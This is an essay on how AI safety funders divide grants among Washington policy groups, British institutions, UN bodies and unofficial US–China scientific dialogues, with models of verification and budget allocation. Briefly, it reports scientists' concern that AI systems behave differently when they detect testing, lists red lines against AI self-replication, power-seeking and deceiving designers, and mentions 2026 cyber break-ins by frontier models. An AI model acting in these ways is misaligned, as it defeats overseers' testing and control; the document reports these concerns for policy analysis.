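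The other common complaint is that the process is slow. Six years passed between the proposal for an advisory body and the first Dialogue, and in that time AI went from a specialist subject to a product with hundreds of millions of users. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* argues that a field like AI needs faster reporting than traditional scientific panels have managed. The most recent steps were much quicker. Diplomats went from the public consultation to an adopted resolution in about six months, and the experts delivered a preliminary report within five months of their appointment. The IPCC usually takes five years or more for a full assessment. An annual report will still be partly out of date when it appears, so it is better suited to establishing that a type of risk exists than to tracking the latest models.

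The argument from cost is stronger. Coefficient Giving and SFF together have been giving the Simon Institute about $1.1 million a year, less than a tenth of what GovAI spent in 2025. The institute also has few competitors. Many groups in Geneva and New York work on digital rights or development, but few specialize in the risks from the most advanced AI systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a partial exception. According to its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter*, it ran three panels and two workshops at the UN-organized AI for Good summit in Geneva, with officials from France, Japan and Singapore and staff from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. If a UN body ever became important, a newcomer would find it hard to match the Simon Institute's years of contact with delegations.

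Low cost alone doesn't justify a grant, because a small grant that changes nothing still wastes money and the grantmaker's time.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum starts with scientists rather than governments. Its International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West. The first was in England in 2023, and the scientists met again in Beijing and Venice in 2024, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Participants included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu.

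The fourth meeting was in Shanghai in July 2025. backiee's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, an unofficial copy of the dialogues' website, lists the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory as the forum's partners. Hinton, Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, attended. The governance experts included former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and Trager, who had published his design for the UN panel two months earlier.

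Each meeting ends with a public statement, and the statements have become more specific about what governments should do. In Beijing the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its designers about whether it could do any of these things.

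In Venice they proposed that national AI safety authorities agree in advance on emergency measures, including model registration, incident reporting and contingency plans. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to show with high confidence that these were safe before deployment, and asked for international funding for research on how countries could verify each other's compliance. Noema called this "the most substantive consensus so far". Its publisher, the Berggruen Institute, hosted the meeting, so the praise isn't independent, but the statement does go further than declaring shared concern.

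The Shanghai statement was mainly about deception. AI systems had begun to behave differently when they could tell they were being tested, and the scientists wanted international cooperation to keep advanced systems under human control.

No government has to act on any of this. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came at least close to the Beijing statement's line on cyberattacks, but the statement set no procedure for deciding whether a system had crossed a line and required nobody to respond if one did. It was useful because it showed that leading Chinese and Western scientists could agree on a list, which helps negotiators guess what the other side might accept.

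### Who pays for the scientists' meetings

The Packard Foundation paid its $300,000 for 2025 from its budget for special initiatives. Its $150,000 for 2026 came from a program on democracy, rights and governance and was for "core support". Packard therefore seems to have moved the dialogues to a more regular part of its budget.

Almost all of SFF's $580,000 recommendation in 2024 came from its Main Track, and the money went through FAR.AI, the technical research organization. Open Philanthropy's two grants, totaling $1.17 million, were for the forum's "work on AI policy", so they may have paid for more than meetings. The forum is not on SFF's 2025 list, so Packard is the only funder with a published 2026 grant for the dialogues.

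### The Oxford China Policy Lab

The Oxford China Policy Lab is a group of researchers who study China's technology policy and its relations with the United States. It does more research than the Safe AI Forum, but it also organizes meetings. On 25 July 2025 it co-hosted a workshop in Shanghai with Trager's Oxford initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety.

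The World AI Conference, China's main AI event, opened in the city the next day with a speech by Premier Li Qiang. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the conference as a hub for policy dialogues and side events because so many experts are in one place. Holding a dialogue there costs less because many of the participants have already paid for the flight. Senior Chinese officials are also nearby, although they may not attend.

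SFF's recommendation for the lab rose from $219,000 in 2024 to $719,000 in 2025. The 2025 amount included a matching pledge, but the unconditional $480,000 alone was more than twice the 2024 total. In 2025 all three of SFF's evaluator tracks and the synthetic average supported the lab, which is rare for an organization on that list. The lab may appeal to evaluators who disagree about international coordination, because expertise on Chinese policy is useful both for making a deal with Beijing and for outcompeting it.

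### Founders Pledge and the wider market for dialogue

Founders Pledge has its own list of dialogues and describes itself, in *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, as one of the largest funders of backchannel diplomacy on those risks. Donors contributed $10.8 million to its catastrophic risks program in 2025, and the program supported 15 grantees. The $10.8 million also covers journalism grants and research on how to end a nuclear war, so the amount for dialogues is smaller.

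Founders Pledge gave Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, $250,000 to help start a dialogue among American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons and other catastrophic risks. It also funded a dialogue on AI governance in Northeast Asia, run by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, and a pilot for US–China talks at the Institute for Security and Technology in California. Another grant paid the Arms Control Negotiation Academy to add AI to its training for negotiators. The 2025 grants that Founders Pledge names include none to the Safe AI Forum or the Oxford China Policy Lab.

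Many of these grantees are American, and most of the Center for a New American Security's work would count as Washington-facing. A funder can therefore support talks with China without sending any money abroad. A count of foreign grantees would leave out these grants and so understate funders' interest in international coordination.

### Do unofficial talks reach anyone who decides?

Participants in unofficial dialogues don't represent a government, so they can speak freely but can't promise anything. In Shanghai, the Chinese participants may have had closer ties to their government than the Western ones had to theirs. Fu Ying spent her career in the Chinese foreign ministry and Xue Lan has long advised the government in Beijing, while the best-known Western participants were university professors. Hinton can get a large audience for a warning, but that is different from having worked with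 the officials who would negotiate with China.

Chinese participants also operate within political limits, so a statement they sign may reflect their own views or what Beijing finds convenient for foreigners to hear. Either would be informative, but an American official who couldn't tell which would have good reason to be cautious.

Founders Pledge has made grants to address these problems. One went to a project of the Brookings and Hoover institutions for "enhancing the impact of Track II outcomes", which implies that the results of dialogues don't reach officials on their own. Another paid for coordination to prevent duplication in what Founders Pledge calls a "fragmented landscape". Both grants are reasonable responses, and they suggest that some earlier dialogue funding paid for meetings that had little effect.

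Defenders of unofficial dialogue often cite the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onward. Historians credit these meetings with helping prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. Many of the scientists advised their governments, so they could pass on technical ideas to people who would use them. But Pugwash is the case people remember, and there is no list of the dialogues that led nowhere, so it doesn't show how often such meetings succeed.

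The other defense is that contacts must exist before a crisis. Libbie Prescott, who leads the Founders Pledge program, argues that open channels make humanity safer when official diplomacy freezes. If an AI system attacked a power grid, for example, the victim's government would need to know quickly whether a rival had ordered the attack or lost control of the system. Unlike someone who had just met the other side's experts, a scientist who had known them for years could ask them and might recognize an honest answer.

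This makes a dialogue something like insurance, which costs money every year whether or not anyone uses it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a dialogue costs $500,000 a year and there is a 2% chance each year of a crisis in which its contacts would be useful. Funders would then spend an average of $25 million on the dialogue for each such crisis. That would be very cheap if the contacts had even a small chance of preventing a war, and expensive if officials already had a working line to each other or had never heard of the scientists. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures, and a funder can influence only some of them, mainly by supporting dialogues whose participants officials already know and trust.

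## Which theories of coordination could justify each choice?

A grant to an AI policy group makes sense only under some theory of coordination, which explains how states would come to restrain or jointly manage dangerous AI and through which body or channel. Washington grants fit the view that American rules already reach most of the industry, or the view that China will bargain seriously only if the United States is well ahead. Grants to British groups fit the hope that good rules spread through trade and example. The Simon Institute's funders may believe in permanent international bodies, and the Safe AI Forum's funders may believe in a deal between the United States and China. Funders have published little about which theory they hold, so most of these matches are inferences from what the grantees do.

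### American rules that reach abroad

Most companies that train the strongest AI models are American, so the US government can regulate most frontier development without a treaty. Its rules can also affect other countries. A company that has to test a model before releasing it at home will usually sell the same tested model abroad, and Washington can block chip exports to firms or countries that reject its conditions. Allies may adopt similar rules because they share suppliers and security concerns with the US, as Japan and the Netherlands did when they restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

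Muehlhauser held a version of this view at Open Philanthropy in 2023. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described how the domestic part could grow. Companies would first notify the government of training runs above a set amount of computing, commonly 10²⁶ operations. Later they would submit a risk assessment, and eventually they would need approval before training. The government could enforce this by preventing any company that refused to comply from obtaining large numbers of advanced chips.

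American companies also run data centers in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, ranks legal claims over these operators as possibly the most far-reaching source of American leverage after chip export controls. The operators could matter more if foreign buyers find substitutes for American chips, though Washington would probably have to negotiate its claims with the host countries.

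In 2026 the United States extended its controls from chips to AI models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and Anthropic suspended both entirely for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that a June executive order created a standing process for government review of frontier models before release. These measures responded to national security concerns, but a safety regulator would need much the same powers.

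If this theory is right, foreign firms and governments will end up meeting American conditions they never negotiated. That would justify grants to RAND, the Horizon fellowships, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and GovAI's new Washington office.

The most serious objection is that American rules can be revoked. President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report their largest training runs. The chip controls, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls the "toothier" part of the American system, survived. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through third countries, or stop a restricted firm from renting equivalent computing through the cloud. American pressure also encourages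 other states to hedge by adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Defenders can reply that the hedge is weak, because Beijing could restrict its companies' future models too. They can also argue that some American policy lasts, since the chip controls have survived three presidencies. That second argument works better for rules that constrain China, which members of both parties have an obvious reason to support, than for rules that constrain American companies. A funder who relies on home-country leverage therefore needs Congress to pass durable laws, which is one justification for the slow work of training staff and building support in both parties.

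### Negotiating from a lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies should first secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by closing loopholes in the chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). With a large lead, American companies would feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and the government would be less afraid to regulate. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large advantage.

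The case depends heavily on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its figures but doesn't make the argument wrong.

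Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives the lead a different use. Anthropic's chief executive wants companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would start by placing outside evaluators inside the companies, then have companies in democratic countries coordinate, and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake. The lead would therefore give the leader time to work on safety.

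*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), suggests that this stock is larger than it looks. In its model, a follower six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that stops. The follower gets 81% of its early progress from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Chip controls could therefore give the leader more time to pause and to respond if its rival broke an agreement. Gan took many of the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed others, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate China's real position.

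This theory supports grants for research on export controls and for security against theft. RAND has defined five levels of protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The third level should stop criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth is meant to stop the most capable states. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company met the third level. The theory also predicts that Beijing will become more willing to accept limits as it falls further behind.

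Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that trying to win the race is a safe way to reach an agreement. The United States might lose. A race could also make war more likely, because states that feared the balance of power was about to shift could be quick to attack in a crisis. And companies in a hurry could lose control of AI systems far more capable than people. Rendall et al. write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American effort to secure a lead might provoke it to race.

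The state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). That is propaganda, but it is also evidence of how an offer made from a position of strength sounds to the weaker party.

Anthropic argues that a close race is the most dangerous situation, because neither side can risk slowing down. The disagreement is mainly about how hard Beijing is already trying to catch up. If it is doing all it can, controls slow it down and provoke little extra effort, but otherwise they may lead it to try harder. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that Beijing has spent on AI and chips, but large industrial subsidies don't show whether a government is racing to build superintelligence. Another risk is that no lead ever seems big enough to start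 talking. Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" in May 2026, so waiting for a lead of 12 to 24 months could postpone serious negotiations by years.

### Rules that spread by trade and example

The European Union has few frontier AI companies but a large market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) describes two forms of the "Brussels Effect." In the *de facto* effect, a company may sell its EU-compliant product everywhere because keeping two versions is expensive. In the *de jure* effect, other governments may copy the law because they think it is good, want to trade more easily with Europe, or are responding to companies that already comply and want their competitors to face the same costs.

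The *de facto* effect requires a market too valuable to abandon, rules stricter than those elsewhere, and a regulator able to enforce them. Customers must also keep buying if compliance makes the product more expensive or less useful, and making a separate version for Europe must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the effect for some of the "high-risk" products in the draft AI Act, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They estimated that high-risk products made up 5–15% of the EU's AI market. They thought the effect less likely for products with regional markets, such as credit scoring.

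Their report came out of GovAI, and Anderljung later worked on the EU's Code of Practice. If European rules spread, a grant that helps one expert improve them could affect companies and laws on several continents. The theory could also justify SFF's support for SaferAI in France and the ILINA Program in Kenya. The bibliography of *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes an ILINA article on using the EU code for AI safety in the Global South.

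Britain has a smaller market and no frontier AI law, so its version of the theory relies on summits and on other governments copying its AI Security Institute. Early results were encouraging, and by September 2024, according to Belfield, the institutes' international network included the United States, Japan, Singapore, Korea, several other countries and the EU's AI Office. Including China in the summits' agreements has been harder. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) notes that China did not join the governments' statement at the 2024 Seoul summit, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges there.

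*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) objects that companies often follow EU rules abroad to avoid costs and exclusion from the market, which doesn't show that anyone there accepts the EU's right to govern them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports a related worry that rules written for Europe may not suit poorer countries with different economies and less capacity to enforce them.

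For catastrophic risk, a bigger problem is that trade spreads rules about products. A company could develop a dangerous model and use it internally without selling it in Europe, or release it only outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that the United States, which has most of the leading developers, was less likely than China to copy the EU's law.

Supporters can reply that the United States doesn't have to copy the law if its companies comply anyway. Belfield thinks international rules on frontier AI need to cover only 5 to 10 of the biggest companies, and most companies that size will want European customers. This argument works well for testing, record-keeping and cybersecurity, which a company can't easily do for just one continent. It is much weaker for a rule that would stop or delay training, because a company could lose more by obeying than by leaving the European market.

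### A permanent body with many members

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Oxford's Robert Trager and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the standard argument for an international institution. AI can cause harm across borders, so a country can regulate its own companies well and still suffer from another country's mistakes. A shared scientific body could persuade governments that they face the same danger. A second organization could then set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance. Access to advanced AI or computing would give countries a reason to join.

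The paper proposes four bodies: a scientific commission, a governance organization, a partnership to spread access to AI, and a joint safety research project. Existing institutions show how such bodies can influence countries that never joined them. Many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, follow its standards because they consider it in their interest. Governments also refuse flights from places that the International Civil Aviation Organization has not certified, and could in principle refuse AI products on similar grounds.

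Under this theory, countries with no AI industry will join early, and companies and larger states will find the resulting standards harder to ignore as more countries adopt them. The theory is the best justification for funding the Simon Institute. It also fits SFF's grant to The Future Society, which helped launch a campaign for global red lines on AI.

Ho and colleagues match each function in their proposals with the problems it could help solve. They find that monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips could help manage geopolitical rivalry, but building scientific consensus could not. Of these three functions, the UN panel has only consensus-building. A funder who wants the UN to restrain an arms race is therefore relying on powers that its new bodies don't have.

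The hardest problem is getting states to join. They may refuse because they expect others to cheat, or because inspectors might learn their secrets. Governments struggled to negotiate chemical weapons inspections and never agreed on a system for biological weapons. Standard-setting is slow, and broad membership makes politicization more likely. New bodies also have to compete for attention. Brookings counted the G7 summit, the UN Dialogue and two other UN-linked meetings in about six weeks in mid-2026, while China prepared its own conference.

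Ho and colleagues suggest matching membership to the task. Small groups of leading or like-minded states may have to handle urgent risks first, while broad membership matters more where countries need long-term consensus. They warn that starting with a small group may make it harder to recruit other countries later. This strengthens the legitimacy argument for involving more countries early, but it doesn't explain why the leading powers would submit to the rules.

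### A deal that experts prepare

A two-country deal between the United States and China, which have most of the advanced AI developers, would cover most of the danger without the approval of 190 other governments. Unofficial dialogues would give governments that later decide to negotiate a list of topics and a group of people who already know each other.

The theory that unofficial talks shape later official ones could justify support for the Safe AI Forum, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the dialogues funded by Founders Pledge. If the theory is right, official talks should take up subjects that unofficial talks covered years before.

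Even talking to a rival carries risks, since a joint project could teach it something dangerous. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four areas of safety research by how much they would expose the participants to such risks. Testing whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons is a poor candidate for cooperation, because the tests can involve national security secrets. Research on shared protocols and ways to verify agreements looks safer. Participants in a dialogue could therefore choose subjects that are useful to both sides and reveal little.

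The more ambitious goal is a treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arsenals, as perhaps the closest precedent. START provided for detailed inspections, had a 15-year limit and allowed withdrawal with six months' notice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop dangerous development. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later.

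### Could either side check?

The main objection to a bilateral deal is that the two sides distrust each other, and any treaty with more members would have the same problem. The United States could stop training larger models only to find that a Chinese company had secretly continued, or the reverse.

Recent proposals concentrate on chips because large training runs need many of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would have each country account for all its large-scale computing, so inspectors could confirm that all of it went to permitted work. It argues that this would be less intrusive than tracking electricity or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how to find the chips, check that known chips aren't being used for a large training run, and confirm that a model's test results are genuine.

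None of this verification work is ready to support a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders could detect a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what either would do about a violation. According to the paper, legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may also block verification before technical limits do.

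In Gan's model, whether an agreement can hold depends partly on the cost of monitoring. Let *W* be the months a country has to respond if its rival cheats, *T* the temptation to cheat, *c* the cost of a unit of monitoring, and *G* what a country gains from cooperating. Deterring a cheat takes at least *T*/*W* units of monitoring, because a country with less time to respond has to watch more closely. But neither country will pay for more than *G*/*c* units, so the agreement can hold only while *W* ≥ *Tc*/*G*.

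In Gan's main example, *W* starts at 12 months. It then shrinks even though both countries obey the pause, because their stocks of chips keep growing and a country that cheated could use them to advance faster. The agreement is no longer sustainable once *W* falls below the minimum.

| Terms of the pause | Minimum response time | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
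| Both sides also do the same safety research | 5.4 months | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 3.4 months | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | 13.8 months | never starts |

These dates are sensitive to Gan's assumed risks. When he replaces them with those of the underlying scenario, the main agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A philanthropist could still plausibly fund research into cheaper monitoring, since cheaper monitoring helps a deal under either set of assumptions and neither government has to agree to the research first.

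Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also consider deterrence as an alternative to racing. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would threaten to sabotage a rival's dangerous project. That might slow both sides without a treaty, but the threat could lead to war, especially if cyberattacks became ineffective and only missiles would work, so they don't expect deterrence to stop AI progress permanently. Verification would give a government a less violent way to find out whether its rival was cheating.

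### Competing plans or stages of one plan?

Some of these theories conflict, most clearly over chips. Anthropic would keep advanced chips from China to protect the American lead. Belfield would offer them as a reward to countries that accept international safeguards, through a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States can't use the same chips both ways at once, and a promise to sell them later may not convince Beijing. The theories also conflict over timing. Negotiating from a lead means waiting, while the argument for unofficial dialogue is that contacts take years to build.

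Much of the remaining disagreement is about order. Belfield's plan starts with domestic regulation in leading countries, which then cooperate through their safety institutes and AI summits. An International AI Agency would grow out of that network, backed by the chip agreement. The United States and its allies would also pool their most advanced AI training in a joint project, whose last phase is "agreements with adversaries". The draft treaty on superintelligence reverses part of this order by starting with China and adding allies later. Both plans need the US government near the beginning and end with many members.

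Money for Washington can be part of a multilateral strategy, because a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States, and two-thirds of the Senate would normally have to approve it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington-facing group, recommends that the government use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on verification. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly combines a longer American lead with continued diplomacy, so that the government has more leverage and negotiations in which to use it. A donor who wanted an international agreement could reasonably fund this work without funding any groups in Geneva.

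American rules also depend on foreign ones, because a rule with no foreign counterpart may not last. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, which argued that the administration should still try to talk to China about it. Companies can make the same argument against any costly safety rule, and it becomes much harder to answer as a rival catches up.

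Gan's model gives the argument some support. In his scenario, a cap on monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if a follower keeps racing, the cap raises the combined chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the follower draws level when both countries' systems are most dangerous. Under a rule that spreads the delay more evenly and requires more safety research, the combined chance is 41% if the danger ends once the first country reaches the finish, and 86% if it doesn't. On these assumptions, a badly designed American rule could be worse than none, and even a good one would leave most of the danger in place until other countries joined.

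Preparing a treaty is slow, so a funder who expects one in 2030 may have to pay for some of the Geneva and dialogue work now, even if Washington has to act first.

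## What does a funder's split reveal about its beliefs?

Two funders could make the same grants, with most of their policy money going to Washington, for different reasons. One may believe that the US government will decide whether AI is safe. The other may give the UN a good chance of mattering but think that donations barely affect what the UN does.

### A small model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a funder assigns the value *p* · *k* · ln(*s*) to spending *s* dollars at a venue, where *p* is the chance that the venue proves decisive and *k* is how strongly money can influence it. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar at a venue worth a little less than the last. The next dollar adds *p* · *k*/*s*. If it added more in London than in Washington, the funder would gain by moving a dollar to London, so under the best split the next dollar adds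 the same amount everywhere. This happens only when spending at each venue is proportional to *p* · *k*.

Funder A thinks the UN has a 10% chance of being the decisive venue. Funder B puts the chance at 25% but thinks money can do much less there.

| Venue | A's *p* | A's *k* | B's *p* | B's *k* | *p* · *k* for both | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 0.60 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 59% |
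| London | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 2.25 | 0.225 | 22% |
| UN | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Unofficial dialogue | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) A and B fund the UN identically even though they disagree about it by a factor of 2.5, so a split alone does not identify the belief behind it. Their disagreement would show in their splits only if they agreed about *k*. If both decided that money could move the UN as far as it moves an unofficial dialogue (*k* = 1), A would give the UN 9% of its budget and B would give 20%.

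Outsiders can still rule out some beliefs. Both funders give Washington 12 times as much as the UN. If either thinks the UN is at least as likely as Washington to be decisive, it must also think that money goes at least 12 times as far in Washington. The corresponding figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is about 14. Someone could believe in a gap that large, since a few nonprofit staff have much less chance of moving nearly 200 governments than of moving one Senate committee.

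The model treats the venues as independent, which is a weakness because money spent in Washington can also help a treaty negotiated in Geneva. The logarithm also makes the first few dollars at any venue extremely valuable, so a funder in the model always gives every venue something. Real funders often give a venue nothing, partly because even a small grant takes a grantmaker's time to investigate.

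### Room to absorb money

A funder may give a venue little because the groups there can't use much money. This limit matters more as the funder's budget grows. With $20 million, funder A would give UN-facing work about $1 million. With $100 million, it would want to give $4.9 million, but if the only suitable group could use just $1.5 million, the share for UN-facing work would fall from 5% to 1.5% without any change in A's beliefs.

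The best evidence is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). The fund (SFF) simulated how its evaluators' curves would have allocated an extra $5 million or $15 million, to show other donors where there was room for more funding.

| Organization | Recommended in 2025 | From the next $5M | From the next $15M |
|---|---|---|---|
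| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | $90,000 | $840,000 |
| RAND Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | $110,000 | $360,000 |
| CLTR | $565,000 | $120,000 | $420,000 |
| GovAI | $756,000 | $110,000 | $290,000 |
| Simon Institute | $400,000 | not listed | not listed |

SFF left out an organization if its extra money came to less than $100,000 and less than 10% of what it had asked for. The Simon Institute was left out, so it would have received under $100,000 of the extra $15 million. With the same share as in the original round, it would have received about $175,000. The institute may have already received everything it asked for, since its original $400,000 is a round number, but SFF doesn't publish the requests.

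A lack of room for more funding can't explain why SFF gave more to Washington than to London, though it might explain part of the gap between London and Geneva. British groups had at least as much room for their size. Six Washington-facing groups would have received about $1.95 million of the extra $15 million and four British ones about $1.04 million, a ratio of 1.9 to 1, compared with 2.4 to 1 in the round itself. Some rows name only the charity that receives the money, but the list is alphabetical, so the project can usually be identified, and these figures rely on that.

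These curves measure how much the evaluators wanted to give, which isn't quite the same as how much a group could spend. An evaluator who expected little from work at the UN would draw a curve for the Simon Institute that fell quickly, even if the institute had ten good candidates ready to hire.

### Where grantmakers and applicants live

Grantmakers know most about the places where they have worked. Caleb Watney, who has run Coefficient Giving's US AI policy work since July 2026, previously worked at the Institute for Progress, the Progressive Policy Institute, the R Street Institute and the Mercatus Center, all in or near Washington. The funder also has staff with British experience. According to Coefficient Giving's staff profiles *Julian Hazell* and *Ed Williams*, Hazell was a research fellow at GovAI before he became a grantmaker in August 2023, and Williams joined as a grantmaker in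 May 2026 after working on AI data centers in the British civil service.

The career descriptions of Watney, Williams and Luke Muehlhauser include no UN jobs. This fits the funding pattern well, since Washington gets the most money, London comes second and Geneva is far behind. But funders also hire people for the places where they already intend to spend. Muehlhauser's 2023 remark that he knew less about policymaking abroad suggests that knowledge guided where the money went. The 2026 hiring round in Washington suggests instead that the decision about where to spend guided the hiring, because Coefficient Giving had decided to expand there before it chose the staff.

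Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, was open to individuals and organizations anywhere in the world and listed international coordination among its subjects. But neither Coefficient Giving nor SFF publishes its rejected applications, so outsiders cannot tell whether few Geneva groups apply or few succeed.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), lack of time probably favors groups that evaluators have already heard of. The fund requires evaluators only to skim every application with guaranteed eligibility. Zvi Mowshowitz, a Freedom Track evaluator in 2025, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) that he had worked well beyond the required hours and still could not seriously investigate every promising application. "Substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable," he wrote. An evaluator in New York or Berkeley probably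 has better rules of thumb for judging a Washington think tank than for judging a training course for diplomats.

### What other donors already cover

A donor who cares about the total going to each venue will give less wherever others already give a lot. Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that grew out of SFF's software, describes the resulting standoff. Donors would rather give last, because whatever others pay leaves them more to spend on the things only they care about, whereas investors want to be first into a good company because early money buys more equity.

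This can make a donor's own split very misleading. Suppose funder A has $20 million, and other donors have already put $28 million into Washington and $2 million into London. A still wants the combined $50 million to follow the shares in the first table.

| Venue | A's target for all donors | Already paid by others | A's own grants | Share of A's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | $29.3M | $28.0M | $1.3M | 6% |
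| London | $11.0M | $2.0M | $9.0M | 45% |
| UN | $2.4M | none | $2.4M | 12% |
| Unofficial dialogue | $7.3M | none | $7.3M | 37% |

A thinks Washington is four times as likely as London to be decisive, but an outsider looking at A's grants would conclude that A had almost given up on Washington.

Other philanthropists do fund Washington policy groups. In April 2026, the Hewlett Foundation's *Philanthropy Must Bridge AI Governance Gap Between Washington and Silicon Valley* listed the recipients of $10 million in exploratory grants for the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. The larger awards went to Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University. RAND, Georgetown, the Carnegie Endowment and the Council on Foreign Relations also received money. Almost every grantee is American.

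Coefficient Giving is expanding in Washington, whereas AI safety funders that were simply filling gaps would be moving away from it. Other donors' giving doesn't explain the small sums going to Geneva either, since Coefficient Giving and SFF appear to be the Simon Institute's main supporters. Gap-filling is a better explanation for Astralis. Its emphasis on Europe and Asia may mean that it thinks larger funders already cover Washington, or that it rates European and Asian governments highly.

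### Political exposure

Donors to policy groups attract attacks, sometimes long after making the grants. In early 2026 Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* criticized Coefficient Giving for donations to criminal justice groups, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice between 2016 and 2018. A spokesperson said the funder had stopped making such grants in 2021. A grantmaker considering a controversial recipient today would have to expect criticism of the grant in the 2030s.

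Political exposure could push an American funder toward either venue. A White House that uses "globalist" as an insult might make the funder nervous about grants for UN work, and more nervous about paying for meetings with Chinese scientists. But lobbying and advocacy in Washington provoked most of the recent criticism, and a course for diplomats in Geneva is unlikely to draw coverage on Fox News. Coefficient Giving's behavior suggests that exposure affects how it works in Washington more than whether it works there. It looks for support from both parties, but its July 2026 hiring notice still describes a plan to "significantly expand our ambition".

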